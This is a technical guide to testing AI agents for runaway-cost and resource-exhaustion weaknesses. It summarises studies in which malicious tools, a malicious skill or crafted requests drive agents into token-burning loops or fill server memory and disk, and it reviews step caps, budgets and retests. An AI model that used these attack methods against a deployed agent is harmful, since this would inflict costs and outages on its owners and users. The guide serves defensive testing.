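- **Compress** replaces the results with short summaries of the facts. Ordinary software writes these by fixed rules, so they require no extra model call.

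The researchers planned 144 sessions to test each method on two groups of 12 tasks, using both Groq and Mistral. In one group, each new result repeated the facts found so far, so the agent didn't need the earlier results. In the other, each result contained a different record that the agent needed for its final answer.

On Mistral, keeping old results that the agent did not need cost 35.9% more than dropping them and 30.0% more than compressing them. On Groq, it cost 22.3% and 21.2% more, respectively. Dropping results the agent did need made most tasks fail, with only two of the 12 succeeding on each provider. With compression, ten succeeded on one provider and 11 on the other, about as many as with the full history.

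These sessions cost very little, and the methods typically differed by around a hundredth of a cent. The experiment is therefore better evidence that compression can preserve what a task needs than that it would save much in a long loop. The growth formula gives a better estimate of the saving. Replacing each 1,000-token result with a 100-token summary would reduce the input for fifty calls from 1,325,000 tokens to 222,500. But compression does not stop the loop, so the agent still needs a step cap.

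If an agent shortens its history, testers should include tasks that depend on an early result. Otherwise a setting that breaks the agent may look like an effective cost control. Testers should also check whether the agent repeats searches after the software removes their results, because losing them could start a new loop.

### Other measurements of tool loops

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) modified tool servers so that the agent had to produce long filler text over several calls before it received the real result. They tested six models on two collections of tool-use tasks. Average output per task reached between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens, 65 to 658 times the normal amount. The agents still completed most tasks.

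The researchers also tried token caps and limits on tool calls. These controls limited the cost of each run, but the attack usually still worked and used most of whatever the limit allowed. A test report should therefore state both whether the limit works and how much a run that reaches it costs, because an attacker may be able to trigger such runs repeatedly.

The looping tools of Lee and colleagues prompted the agent to repeat text, go back to an earlier stage of checking, or take on side tasks. No single call looked abnormal. The researchers added the 14 tools to the 44 that the coding agent Qwen-Code already had, and ran it on seven programming problems that every model could normally solve. Average token use rose 142-fold with MiniMax-M2, from 45,900 to 6.5 million, and 5.5-fold with DeepSeek-V3.2.

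The agents could take up to 1,000 turns, and this high limit partly explains the largest figures. Some runs stopped only when they ran out of budget, without giving an answer. Lee and colleagues also tried suppressing words such as "wait" that tend to prolong a model's reasoning. Shorter reasoning does not stop a loop that uses tokens through repeated calls, and in a simpler agent with this setting on, token use still rose by as much as 15-fold.

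Depending on the task, the harm can go beyond higher costs to less accurate answers. In the simpler agent without that setting, most models' accuracy on science questions hardly changed, even though token use rose 2.5-fold to 10.8-fold. On a set of programming problems, three models' accuracy fell below 10%.

In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea in a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, with three commercial models. They installed a malicious skill, a set of instructions and software that teaches the agent a new task. Cumulative input rose 2.7-fold to 16.4-fold over an ordinary request. According to *Persistent Billable State*, an earlier version of the study reported a 6-fold to 7-fold increase.

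In OpenClaw, output rose about 2-fold to 16-fold, much less than in Zhou and colleagues' simulated agent. One likely reason is that the models in OpenClaw could write a script to produce the filler instead of generating it token by token. A simulation without such tools may overstate how much output an attack can cause. Scripting did not eliminate the extra token use, however, because the agent still had to send its growing history to the model on each call.

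One of their runs also shows why testers should include failures in the totals. At the most demanding setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 310,394 input tokens and did not return the expected result. The run cost about $1.01, compared with $0.19 for an ordinary request. An average over only successful runs would leave out this run, the most expensive in the study.

### Why amplification factors cannot be ranked

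These studies report increases from less than 3-fold to more than 14,000-fold. Each study counts something different and divides it by a different baseline, so the largest increase is not necessarily the most serious weakness.

| Source | What it counts | What it divides by | Largest factor | Amount behind that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Persistent Billable State* | Input tokens in a session | Input tokens in the session's first call | 14,293 | Not stated; no priced session cost more than $3.40 |
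| Zhou and colleagues | Output tokens per task | Output tokens with the normal tool | 658 | 57,255 tokens |
| Forcepoint, reported by SC Media | Simulated cost under attack | Simulated cost of a protected agent under the same attack | 500 | $10 |
| Lee and colleagues | All tokens per task | All tokens without the looping tools | 142 | 6.5 million tokens |
| Dong and colleagues | Input tokens per request | Input tokens for an ordinary request | 16.4 | 218,697 tokens, about $0.29 |

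The figure of 14,293 needs the most care because the first call in DoW-BENCH can be tiny. The user's request is only two to ten tokens long, so even a modest total produces a huge factor. Ordinary sessions also score highly on this measure, with medians between about 24 and 55 on five of the six model families. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a run of the research assistant, which starts with a 2,000-token call, would grow by the same factor to about 28.6 million input tokens and cost $57.

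The same problem arises with a single test. Suppose the endless-page probe takes the research assistant to the test's ceiling of 100 steps. With the model fees and a simulated fee for each search, the run costs $16.55. A tester could report that one result in several ways:

| Reference amount | Factor |
|---|---|
| The same probe with a working cap of 20 steps, $0.91 | 18 |
| The longest ordinary task, $0.211 | 78 |
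| The typical task, $0.085 | 195 |
| Input tokens of the first call, 2,000 (comparing input only) | 3,813 |

All four factors are correct. The comparison with the longest ordinary task is usually the most useful to an owner because it shows how far the run exceeded anything a customer normally needs. The comparison with the capped run shows what a step cap would save.

A high factor may also mean that ordinary use takes few tokens. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the 658-fold increase came from the combination of model and task collection that had the lowest average output under attack of all 12. The highest average, 90,298 tokens, was only a 95-fold increase because that model wrote more without the attack. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, GLM-4.6 used 33.8 million tokens, five times as many as MiniMax-M2, but its factor was lower, at 101. In *Clawdrain*, the 16.4-fold increase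 on Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $0.29, while a 5.1-fold increase on Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $1.01.

The factor by which an attack increases costs may not carry over to another model, even when measured the same way. *A2M* (2026) tuned malicious tools against GLM-4.6 and increased its costs 32.4-fold. Without further tuning, the tools increased costs on four other models 2.7-fold on average. A report should name the model and give the total cost and number of steps alongside any factor. The owner should repeat the probes after changing the model.

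## Testing memory and disk on the agent's server

An agent can fill its server's memory or disk while using few tokens. Suppose a user asks the research assistant to download a 1 GB file and confirm that it has arrived. If the download tool returns only a short message, the run uses two model calls and about 5,000 tokens. It costs about $0.015, less than a fifth of the cost of a typical task. If the agent never deletes the files, 100 such requests fill a 100 GB disk for about $1.50. The rate limiter would accept all 100 within two minutes, and the spending would not reach the owner's $50 cap on model use.

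### Why token limits do not protect the server

Token counts are a poor guide to memory use even when nobody is attacking the agent. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran the coding agent Claude Code on software engineering tasks, 111 times with one model and 33 times with another, and recorded its memory use every second. The number of output tokens barely correlated with peak memory (−0.14). Peak memory depended instead on the command the agent ran. Shell commands reached an average peak of 4 GB in one software project and 291 MB in another.

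*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that gives each part of a task a token budget. It leaves the number of tool calls, the time each call takes and the size of its result to separate limits, because a tool can run without using any model tokens. Even those limits would miss a 1 GB file that a tool saves to disk and reports in one line, so the tester needs readings from the server itself.

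### How long an agent keeps its data

The right test depends on when the agent releases the memory or disk space it uses. Luo and colleagues distinguish three lifetimes for that space. In the table, an exchange is one user message and everything the agent does to answer it.

| When the agent releases the data | Test | What to measure | Sign of a weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one exchange | One heavy request | Highest use during the request | A peak close to the server's capacity |
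| When the session ends | Many requests in one session | Use after each answer | A steady rise that disappears when the session ends |
| Never | Many sessions, with at least one request in each | Use after each session has ended | A steady rise that remains |

A test that starts a new session for every request will miss data that builds up within a session. Sending all the requests in one session will show the build-up, but not whether the agent cleans up after the session ends.

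An attacker who gets only one exchange with the agent has to exhaust the server with a single request. OSV's *CVE-2025-32393* (2026), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, describes how this could happen in AutoGPT. The agent read news feeds without limiting processing time or memory, so one very deeply nested file could use up the memory. The nested files that Luo and colleagues made for their tests had about 15 million levels but took up only about 100 MB each, so a limit on file size may let them through.

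A single request can also repeat a small operation many times. NVD's *CVE-2025-32422 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes another AutoGPT weakness. Each download had a time limit, but nothing limited the number of downloads or the total space they used. At about 100 MB each, 100 downloads would fill a 10 GB disk.

Luo and colleagues describe an agent that kept every message, plan and tool result in memory until the session ended. A user who repeatedly asked it to read a whole database table could add another copy of the table to memory each time. By default, the agent did not send this history to the model, so the input did not grow and the session never reached the model's context limit. The rising cost that reveals a long history in other agents would not appear here.

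According to OSV's *CVE-2026-33232*, AutoGPT also had a download function that created a temporary file for every request and never deleted it. Anyone could call the function without logging in. Once the disk was full, the database and other services could fail, making the system unavailable to every user. The function only served files, so an attacker could presumably have filled the disk without triggering any model calls.

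Session data can last much longer than the owner expects if sessions don't expire. An attacker can leave one session open and start another, and the agent will keep the data from both. The tester should run the many-sessions test twice, once closing each session and once leaving them all open, then check whether the agent eventually clears the idle ones.

### Taking the readings

Memory peaks can be very short. In the most extreme task that Zheng and colleagues measured, memory use averaged 264 MB, peaked at 4,060 MB and fell back within seconds. A monitor that takes a reading every minute would probably miss this peak. It is more reliable to have Linux record the highest memory use of a group of processes. Zheng and colleagues' tool reads that figure for each command the agent runs.

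Detecting a slow rise requires repeated measurements, because one high reading after an exchange proves little. Some programs keep freed memory for a while in case they need it again, and caches often grow to a set size and then stop. A rise that continues over dozens of repetitions is good evidence that the agent is not releasing data.

The tester can estimate how many sessions would fill the disk without actually filling it. If 30 closed sessions each leave 200 MB on disk and 60 GB is still free, the disk has room for about 300 more sessions. This estimate assumes steady growth and no scheduled clean-up, so the tester should ask the owner about clean-up jobs and continue the test until one has run.

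Retries are worth including in memory tests. In 136 of Zheng and colleagues' 144 runs, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. Memory could build up over these retries, and in the worst case 502 MB remained in use. A tester who has already built a download tool that always fails can also record memory while the agent retries it.

### How files can build up despite working limits

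Luo and colleagues illustrate permanent storage with simplified code from a popular agent that downloads files for jobs such as literature reviews. The agent has a 30-second download timeout, which keeps each file to about 300 MB, and a limit of ten exchanges (turns) per session. Both limits work as intended. When the user starts a new session, the agent clears the old conversation from memory but leaves the downloaded files on disk.

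With one download per turn, a session can leave 3 GB of files on the disk. An attacker who keeps starting new sessions would fill an empty 10 GB disk on the 34th download, during the fourth session. At 30 seconds per download, that takes 17 minutes. A tester who checked the timeout and the turn limit separately would find that both work and could easily conclude that the agent is safe, even though nothing limits the total size of all stored files.

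An agent decides for itself which earlier material to use, so its developers can't easily predict when a file will no longer be needed. They often keep every file to avoid breaking a later task.

The tester should measure the whole disk, including logs and temporary folders, as well as the folder where the agent saves its downloads. Luo and colleagues studied why the five best-known agents in their sample retained data. They found that 62.1% of the places in the code that stored data permanently served the developers' own purposes, such as logging, and the other 37.9% belonged to tools such as the downloader. Tenable's *CVE-2025-32425* reports that AutoGPT's container logs had no size limit, so heavy use alone could fill the disk.

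Ordinary web software has similar faults. In *Careless Retention and Management*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues examined four popular Java web servers for places where request data could stay in memory, and found 25 exploitable weaknesses. With an agent, the tester also has to find a request that leads the model to choose the right tool.

### How AgentDoS searches for weaknesses

AgentDoS automates this search as follows:

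1. It scans the code for operations that can use a lot of memory or disk space, such as adding to a list, fetching a web page, reading a nested document or writing a file. It also traces which functions lead to each operation.
2. It infers how long the agent keeps the data. Before this step, a person marks the code that handles a message and the code that deletes a session. If a variable exists only inside one function, the agent releases its memory when the function ends. If deleting the session resets the variable, the data lasts for the session. For files, AgentDoS looks for a command that deletes them. The researchers ran the agent to settle unclear cases.
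3. It discards operations that user input cannot affect and those with a size check.
4. A language model writes a normal-sounding request that should lead the agent to the operation. It works from the names of the functions on the path and the agent's standing instructions, which AgentDoS captures by sending the agent a greeting and recording what goes to the model.
5. AgentDoS sends the request and records which code ran and how much memory or disk space the agent used. It uses one continuous session for session data and new sessions for the other two lifetimes.
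6. The language model revises the request using this feedback. If the agent did not reach the operation, the model tries to make the request lead to the right tool. If the agent did reach it, the model tries to increase resource use, for example by pointing the agent to one of the researchers' large or nested files.
7. The process repeats until the agent stops responding or the time runs out.

AgentDoS reports that a probe has found a weakness only if the agent stops responding while carrying out the suspect operation. This strict rule, called the oracle, produced no false alarms in the study. With this rule, AgentDoS does not report a steady leak unless the leak brings the agent down during the test.

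#### The resource score

To compare requests, AgentDoS calculates how much of the server's total memory or disk space each one uses. If the agent should release the data after one exchange, the score uses the peak:

*R* = 100 × (highest use during the request − use before it) / total capacity

If the data lasts for the session or permanently, the score uses what remains:

*R* = 100 × (use after the request − use before it) / total capacity

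Suppose a server has 4 GB of memory, with 1 GB in use before a request, 3 GB at the peak and 1.1 GB afterwards. The first formula gives 50 and the second gives 2.5. The lower score can still indicate a serious problem, because 30 requests that each leave 0.1 GB in use would fill the remaining 3 GB.

To choose which request to revise next, AgentDoS averages this score with another for how closely the request matches the target operation. It then subtracts a point for each time it has already chosen that request, so it doesn't keep revising the same one.

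The search works better on a small machine because the score is a percentage of capacity. On a server with 64 GB, the 100 MB left behind in the example would score only 0.16, giving AgentDoS little basis for choosing that request over one that left nothing.

### What AgentDoS found

Luo and colleagues tested the 20 agents with their default settings, which took an average of about six hours of processor time per agent.

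The searches of 2,025 suspect places in the code took 119 hours of processor time, an average of about three and a half minutes each. Few can have run for the full 20 minutes allowed, and the rule for skipping unpromising places after three minutes must have ended most of them.

Of the 36 weaknesses that AgentDoS found, 15 had received CVE identifiers (numbers in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities) by the time of publication. The 36 break down as follows:

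| When the agent releases the data | Suspect places | Memory weaknesses | Disk weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one exchange | 1,566 | 11 | 6 |
| When the session ends | 286 | 5 | 0 |
| Never | 173 | 0 | 14 |

All the weaknesses involving permanent data affected the disk, and all those involving session data affected memory. A tester with little time could therefore start by watching memory within a session and disk space across sessions. However, only five weaknesses involved session data, which is too few to rule out other combinations.

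Suspect places that stored data permanently also most often led to a confirmed weakness. About 8% of them did, compared with about 1% of those that released data after one exchange. An attacker can fill permanent storage gradually, without finding a single request that exhausts it.

#### Which parts of the method mattered

Luo and colleagues removed parts of AgentDoS one at a time and reran it. They also compared it with AgentFuzz, from *Make Agent Defeat Agent* by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, which is designed to find weaknesses such as code injection, where an attacker gets the agent to run hostile code. For this comparison, they gave AgentFuzz the list of suspect places and the oracle from AgentDoS. The table shows how many of 38 known weaknesses each version found. Luo and colleagues identified two of the 38 by hand.

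| Version | Weaknesses found |
|---|---|
| Complete AgentDoS | 36 |
| With standard first requests instead of tailored ones | 31 |
| With random choice of which request to revise | 25 |
| With no revision | 16 |
| AgentFuzz | 3 |

Revising the requests made the largest difference. Without revision, AgentDoS found fewer than half of the known weaknesses, even though a model had written the first requests using information from the source code. Someone testing by hand should expect to rewrite a request several times and check the server readings after each attempt.

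Liu and colleagues built AgentFuzz for a different purpose, so the comparison is weak evidence of which tool is better. The reasons for its 35 misses are more useful. In 30 cases, its requests reached the suspect operation but did not use enough resources to stop the agent. In the other five, it started a new session for every request, so session data never built up. If a test report states only that the probes "covered" the download tool, readers can't tell whether either problem occurred. The report should also state how much data the tool handled and whether the requests shared a session.

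Luo and colleagues have published the set of agents and the comparison tools, but they give the AgentDoS prototype only to researchers who pass a review, to reduce the risk of misuse. An agent's owner can run the three tests by lifetime without the prototype, using a few prepared files, a script that opens and closes sessions, and readings from the server.

### What the results mean for a larger server

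The study's default of 4 GB of memory is realistic for a small installation, since the setup guide for Dify, a platform for building agents, lists 4 GiB as the minimum. The default 10 GB disk is tighter, because the container images that Zheng and colleagues used for coding tasks took up 2.9 to 17.3 GB each before the agent stored anything.

A larger server may be enough for data that the agent releases after one exchange, if something else limits the size of a request. But a request that can repeat a download without limit will eventually fill any disk. Heavy requests can also arrive together. At its full request rate, the research assistant has about 40 runs in progress, so if each peaks at 500 MB, the server could need 20 GB at once. The tester should send the heaviest permitted request alone, then send many copies in parallel.

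Processor load is a poor warning sign of a memory shortage. Zheng and colleagues calculate that if a machine with 128 GB of memory reserved enough for each coding agent's peak use, it could hold only 32 to 64 of their agents, and its processors would be less than 36% busy.

Permanent data will still fill a larger disk, only later. In the download example, a 1 TB disk would take about 28 hours to fill instead of 17 minutes. With 20 sessions downloading at once, it would fill in less than an hour and a half if the network could keep up. The report should state how long the production server's disk would take to fill, so that the owner can judge whether a daily clean-up or an alert to staff would come soon enough.

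A real deployment may fare better or worse than the test if its settings differ. Its owner may have added a storage limit that the default installation lacks, but it may not have the memory limits that Luo and colleagues set on their containers. According to Docker's *Resource constraints*, a container has no resource limits by default. If it uses up the machine's memory, Linux starts killing processes to free some, which can include other important applications. A memory fault that stops one agent in the test could therefore stop unrelated services in production.

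A container can also use more memory than its limit suggests. If the owner sets only Docker's main memory limit and the machine has swap space (disk space that serves as extra memory), the container can use the same amount again in swap. A container with a 4 GB limit could then use 8 GB in total, and it may slow down badly before it fails, so the tester should record swap use too. Docker's guide covers limits on memory, processors and graphics cards but not disk space, so a memory limit on a container doesn't show that it has a disk limit.

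### When an innocent user triggers the failure

Luo and colleagues point out that an attacker could fill most of the server's disk or memory and stop just short of the limit. The next customer's ordinary download would then make the agent fail, and the logs would make that customer appear responsible. The researchers do not report testing this, but it would be possible wherever customers share storage that the agent doesn't clear.

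A tester can reproduce the situation safely on the test copy by nearly filling the disk with a dummy file, then running an ordinary task from a second account. For the research assistant, the tester could leave 500 MB free and ask for a 1 GB file. A well-built agent would refuse the download with a clear error, delete any partial file and continue to answer questions that need no download. If the database fails or every customer loses access, the agent needs a reserve of disk space that downloads cannot use.

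The tester should then check whether the server's records show which account stored the most data. If they show only the last request before the failure, the owner could block the wrong customer and leave the attacker's files on the disk. Recording each account's storage use would prevent this mistake and give the owner the figures needed to enforce a limit for each customer.

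## Checking limits in code and configuration, and retesting after a fix

When a probe runs for 100 steps or fills a disk, the tester learns that nothing stopped it, but not where the limit should have been. A reviewer who reads the agent's code and settings can often find that place quickly, along with gaps the probes missed. But a limit that looks right in the code may not work when the agent runs, so the tester still has to probe it, and probe it again after any fix.

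### What to look for

| Limit | What the reviewer should find | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Step cap | A number that applies to every run, and what it counts | A calling program that catches the error and starts the run again |
| Timeouts | One for each tool call and one for the whole run | A tool that keeps working after the agent has stopped waiting |
| Output limit | A maximum sent with every model call, including calls that write summaries | A library that drops the setting before sending the request |
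| Retry limit | The number of attempts in the agent, the framework and the client library | Layers that multiply: three attempts at each of three layers make 27 |
| Session budget | A running total of tokens or money, and the point where the software checks it | A total that restarts when the user opens a new session |
| Deletion rules | The code that removes files, logs and session data, and what triggers it | A clean-up that runs only after a successful task |

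The reviewer needs the running service's settings as well as the repository, because an environment variable or command-line option can override the value in the code.

Multiplying the limits together also helps. In experiments on their Bounded Autonomy design, Chen and colleagues allowed 100 model calls per run and, for one of their models, 32,000 output tokens per call. Together, these limits permit 3.2 million output tokens, which would cost $32 at the research assistant's prices, though each limit looks reasonable alone. They also capped the run's total tokens, but an agent without such a cap could spend the full $32.

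### Default step caps in agent frameworks

If the agent's own code sets no step cap, the framework may supply one. The defaults differ widely, and so do the units.

| Framework | Default cap per run | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns | An error, or a fallback answer if the developer has written one |
| LangGraph for JavaScript | 25 super-steps | An error |
| Google's Agent Development Kit | 500 model calls | An error |

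OpenAI's *Running agents* describes the error and the optional fallback but not the default number. The figure of 10 comes from Tessl's copy of the reference for version 0.6.0, so a reviewer should confirm it for the installed version. A turn is one model call and any tool calls that result from it. The longest of the research assistant's 40 ordinary tasks takes nine steps, so this default would leave only one to spare.

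LangChain, which develops LangGraph, documents the cap of 25 super-steps. A super-step is one round of work in the agent's graph, and in a simple agent the model call and the tool call are separate rounds. A run of 20 model calls with a tool call between each would need 39 super-steps. An owner who wants to allow 20 model calls and enters "20" would stop the agent after about ten.

The Python version raises the same error. LangChain's *GraphRecursionError* explains how to increase the cap, with an example that sets it to 1,000. A reviewer should search for values like that, because developers may have copied them from an example or added them to get past an error.

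Google's *Runtime Configuration* gives a default cap of 500 model calls and warns that zero or a negative number removes the cap. A reviewer could easily misread zero as allowing no calls. Google's Java reference documents the error raised when a run exceeds the cap. A cap of 500 would be too high to protect the research assistant's budget, because a looping run passes the owner's $50 daily spending cap at step 181.

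Raising an error at the cap stops the spending, but the user may get nothing for the money already spent. In the LangChain forum question *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi reports that the caller does not receive the agent's partial work once LangGraph raises the error. Users who see only an error are likely to ask again and pay for the same run twice. A fallback answer that asks for a narrower question, like the one in OpenAI's example, reduces that risk.

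Tool timeouts also need checking. In OpenAI's framework, a tool that exceeds its timeout raises an error only if the developer has chosen that behaviour. Otherwise the run may continue, and the model can call the slow tool again.

### What a scan of public tool servers found

*Persistent Billable State* includes a scan of public code for MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to agents, and for transports, which carry the messages. The researchers collected source code up to 30 March 2026 and identified 4,535 candidate repositories. They excluded tests, examples and documentation, then set aside 705 repositories that had no suitable code left in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript or Go.

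They searched the remaining 3,830 repositories for wording typical of four kinds of safeguard: token or context limits, request rate limits, limits on turns or tool calls, and spending budgets. Only 71 repositories (1.9%) contained any of them. Of these, 67 had one kind and four had two or three.

The researchers then checked a sample by hand. They confirmed all 20 of the positive results they sampled and found no visible safeguard in the 20 sampled repositories that the scan had marked as having none. The sample also included 20 borderline cases that tested the filters. A sample of 20 is small. If the scan had missed a safeguard in one repository in ten, a sample that size would still include none of the misses about 12% of the time. The researchers therefore also examined 80 repositories marked as having none, 60 of which they chose because they contained loosely related terms. Three looked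 as if they might have a safeguard, but they had only general controls on pacing.

The scan is good evidence that agent owners can't rely on tool servers to limit spending. It is much weaker evidence about agents, because a tool server doesn't normally control how many model calls an agent makes or have access to their cost. *Persistent Billable State* itself argues that the software running the agent should enforce spending limits.

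The scan also could not detect limits that a provider or gateway enforces. For example, LiteLLM's *Agent Iteration Budgets* describes a gateway that can cap model calls and spending in each session, even if the agent's own code sets no limit.

The LiteLLM gateway's caps depend on a session ID sent with each call, and it has a setting that requires callers to supply one. A tester should send some calls with no ID and others with a new ID each time, to see whether either set avoids the caps. A reviewer who finds no limit in the code should report "not found in code" and ask the owner which systems the calls pass through between the agent and the provider, since a limit may be set there.

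### The four limits proposed with DoW-BENCH

The paper on DoW-BENCH, the test system for tool results that keep an agent running, also proposes four limits. The agent's software checks them before it sends a tool result back to the model. The table shows the moderate thresholds, the middle of three sets, next to the research assistant's longest ordinary task.

| Limit | Moderate setting | Longest ordinary task |
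|---|---|---|
| Prompt size | 20,000 input tokens in a turn, 50,000 in a session | 14,000 in the largest call, 72,000 in all |
| Growth | See the rule below | 1,500 tokens a step |
| Number of calls | 5 tool-using turns in a row, 3 calls in a turn, 15 in all | 8 tool-using turns in a row |
| Spending | $0.10 | $0.17 in model fees |

The growth limit compares each prompt with the one before. If *p*₁ is the number of input tokens in the first call and Δ*p* is the increase since the previous call, the limit stops the run when:

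Δ*p* > 10,000, or Δ*p* > 2,000 and Δ*p*/*p*₁ > 3

For the research assistant, whose first call has 2,000 input tokens, this means any increase of more than 6,000 tokens. The 2,000-token minimum prevents the ratio from stopping sessions only because they began with a very short prompt.

The researchers replayed 41 recorded attacks against all three sets of thresholds, and the limits stopped every one. In replays of one attack of each type, the growth limit mattered most. Without it, five of the six attacks ran for two to four more turns and cost 4.2 to 14.7 times as much before another limit stopped them. A replay is a fairly easy test, though, because a recorded attack does not change in response to the defence. The limits stopped 23 of 25 live attack sessions before the next model call, and the provider rejected the other two for being too large.

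The moderate call limit interrupted ordinary work. The researchers tried 60 long workflows that each needed eight to 12 steps, and the limit interrupted all of them at the sixth turn. It would stop the research assistant's longest ordinary task at the same point. The researchers then changed the rule to let a long series of tool calls continue unless the history was also growing abnormally. The revised limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, but the $0.10 spending cap still stopped seven. *Persistent Billable State* advises owners to derive their own thresholds instead of copying these.

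#### Extending the budget when the agent makes progress

A fixed spending cap stops a long task at the same point as a stuck one. The researchers therefore tried a budget that starts at $0.10, rises to $0.13 when the agent has reached seven of ten milestones, and to $0.16 after all ten. The software running the agent checks each milestone itself, so neither the model nor a tool can raise the budget by claiming progress.

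Mistral Small 4 attempted 24 tasks under each policy, with the other three limits off. It completed 13 tasks under the fixed $0.10 cap, which cut off nine, and 22 under the extended budget, which cut off none. The average session cost $0.099 with the fixed cap and $0.113 with the extended budget.

Much of this difference arose because the cap was close to the tasks' normal cost. Run order also affected the results under the fixed cap. The agent completed four of 12 tasks when the fixed cap was tested first and nine of 12 when it was tested second, probably because the provider had by then cached part of the input and charged less for it. With the extended budget, the agent completed 11 of 12 in either position.

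The researchers did not try a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have completed just as many tasks. The extended budget, however, still stops a run that makes no progress at about $0.10. It also needs milestones that software can check, which is practical for a refund or a database update but much harder for an open-ended research question.

### Limits that exist but fail

A setting labelled "budget" may only send an email alert without stopping the spending. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was spending more than $800 a minute. If someone had read an alert and shut the agent down 15 minutes later, the delay would have cost at least another $12,000. To check whether a budget stops spending, the tester sets it to a very small sum on the test account, spends past it, and sends another paid request.

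A prepaid balance caps spending only if it can run out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, describes a weekend coding session that cost Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, $1,000. Jenkins had set up a token wallet that charged a card another $1,000 whenever the balance was used up, and he learned of the cost when he glanced at a usage dashboard during dinner. Many of the company's staff had limits and needed approval to exceed them, but Jenkins did not. A reviewer should look for automatic top-ups and check for a maximum number per day or month, because the top-up amount limits only the size of each charge, not the total.

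**A check made only between calls can let a run exceed its cap.** The cost counter and the proxy in Khan's tests checked this way and let one call too many through. In the DoW-BENCH replays, one attack cost $0.128 before the limits stopped it, despite the $0.10 cap. The excess can be much larger when single calls are expensive. Suppose the research assistant had a cap of $0.25 per run and had spent $0.24. The short puzzle with 20,000 hidden reasoning tokens costs $0.207, so the run would end at $0.447, almost 80% over the cap.

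**Parallel runs.** Suppose all of an agent's sessions share a $10 cap, and the software checks the recorded total once, when a session starts. Fifty sessions start together. Each one reads a total of $0, passes the check and then spends $0.50:

50 × $0.50 = $25

The owner pays two and a half times the cap even though the code contains the cap and checks it every time. If the sessions had started one after another, the same software would have stopped at $10, after the 20th. If *N* sessions pass the check together when the recorded total is *S*, and each spends *c*, the final total is *S* + *N* × *c*. With $9.50 already spent, the 50 sessions would bring the total to $34.50.

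This requires no unusual access because the research assistant's API lets one key start 50 runs in less than a minute. Checking before every model call would reduce the excess but not eliminate it. If each call cost $0.05, 50 calls could still pass the check at the same time and cost $2.50 in total.

### Reserving tokens before each call

Khan's remedy of reserving the cost in advance would also work here. With the $10 cap, each session would have to reserve $0.50 in one indivisible operation before it starts, so no two sessions could claim the same money. The software would accept 20 sessions and refuse the other 30.

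Chen and colleagues apply this principle to model tokens in Bounded Autonomy, a design from November 2026. It works as follows:

1. Before a run, the software hosting the agent loads a fixed plan of subtasks. Each has a test of completion that the agent cannot see or change.
2. Each subtask receives a token budget once. Retrying or renaming it brings no more.
3. Before each model call, a gateway reserves enough tokens for the whole input and the longest permitted answer. Afterwards it deducts what the call actually used and releases the rest.
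4. If a subtask runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the software may try to resume it from verified progress. A run gets at most three such attempts, which share a separate pool of 10% of the run's total tokens. Nothing refills the pool.

Because the gateway reserves tokens before each call, a task can need a larger budget than the tokens it ends up using. The research assistant's typical task uses 26,500 tokens over five calls. By the last call it has used 18,200, and the gateway must then reserve 8,000 for the input and 4,000 for the longest permitted answer. The task needs a budget of at least 30,200 tokens, even though some of them will be returned unused. With a budget of 27,000, the gateway would refuse the final call of a typical run.

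Chen and colleagues set budgets from records of ordinary runs. They start near the 95th percentile of what tasks needed, adjust that figure using tasks not used in the estimate, and add a 2% margin.

They tested the design on 127 customer-service tasks and compared it with an agent that had the same plan of subtasks but lacked the new budgets and recovery rules. The table gives the results for a Qwen model at the highest intensity of each attack.

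| Condition | Tokens without and with the design | Tasks completed without and with the design |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 179,400 and 179,800 | 76% and 76% |
| Filler added to the history up to four times | 274,700 and 212,800 | 57% and 43% |
| One tool result with 512 KiB of added text | 912,800 and about 211,000 | 3 percentage points lower with the design |
| Up to four false timeout errors | 218,300 and 207,200 | 43% and 48% |

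The design added almost no overhead in ordinary use and worked very well against the oversized tool result. It saved tokens against repeated filler, but the agent completed fewer tasks, so an attacker who could no longer drive up token costs could still disrupt the service. The design saved few tokens on false errors, but four errors had added only about 39,000 tokens without it. An endless retry loop would better test that part of the design.

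Across all intensities, the recovery pool raised the agent's task completion rate from 21% to 58% under the filler attack, from 23% to 64% for oversized results, and from 31% to 55% for false errors. If an owner adds a strict budget with no way to resume, many interrupted tasks are likely to fail.

Like Khan's guarantee, this one fails if a provider bills for hidden reasoning beyond the output limit. The gateway then ends the run, but only after the excess has occurred. The token ledger also leaves out fees for paid tools. The token cap applies to a single run, so it would not by itself stop 50 runs from overspending a shared account. To prevent that, the owner would need the same kind of reservation at the account level.

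### Retesting after a fix

The tester first repeats the original probe on both the old version and the fixed one, with the same model, tools and settings. If the old version no longer fails, something else has changed, perhaps the model, and a pass on the fixed version proves little. The trace should show which limit stopped the run, and the recorded cost should include the last call. If the fix is to a shared limit, the tester also has to send the requests in parallel.

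Next come variants that stay just under each new threshold. For the research assistant, they might look like this, with one new limit on at a time:

| New limit | Variant | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps a run | Many runs of 19 steps | Whether anything limits the total across runs |
| 10,000 tokens of growth a call | Tool results that add 9,999 tokens each time | Whether a limit on prompt size or spending stops the run |
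| $0.25 a run | Cheap calls up to $0.24, then an expensive one | How far the run can overshoot |
| 1 GB of downloads a session | 990 MB in each of several sessions | Whether the agent deletes the files between sessions |

In the first variant, a 19-step run costs about $0.65 in model fees and never reaches the step cap. In under a minute and a half, one key can start the 78 runs needed to use up the $50 daily cap.

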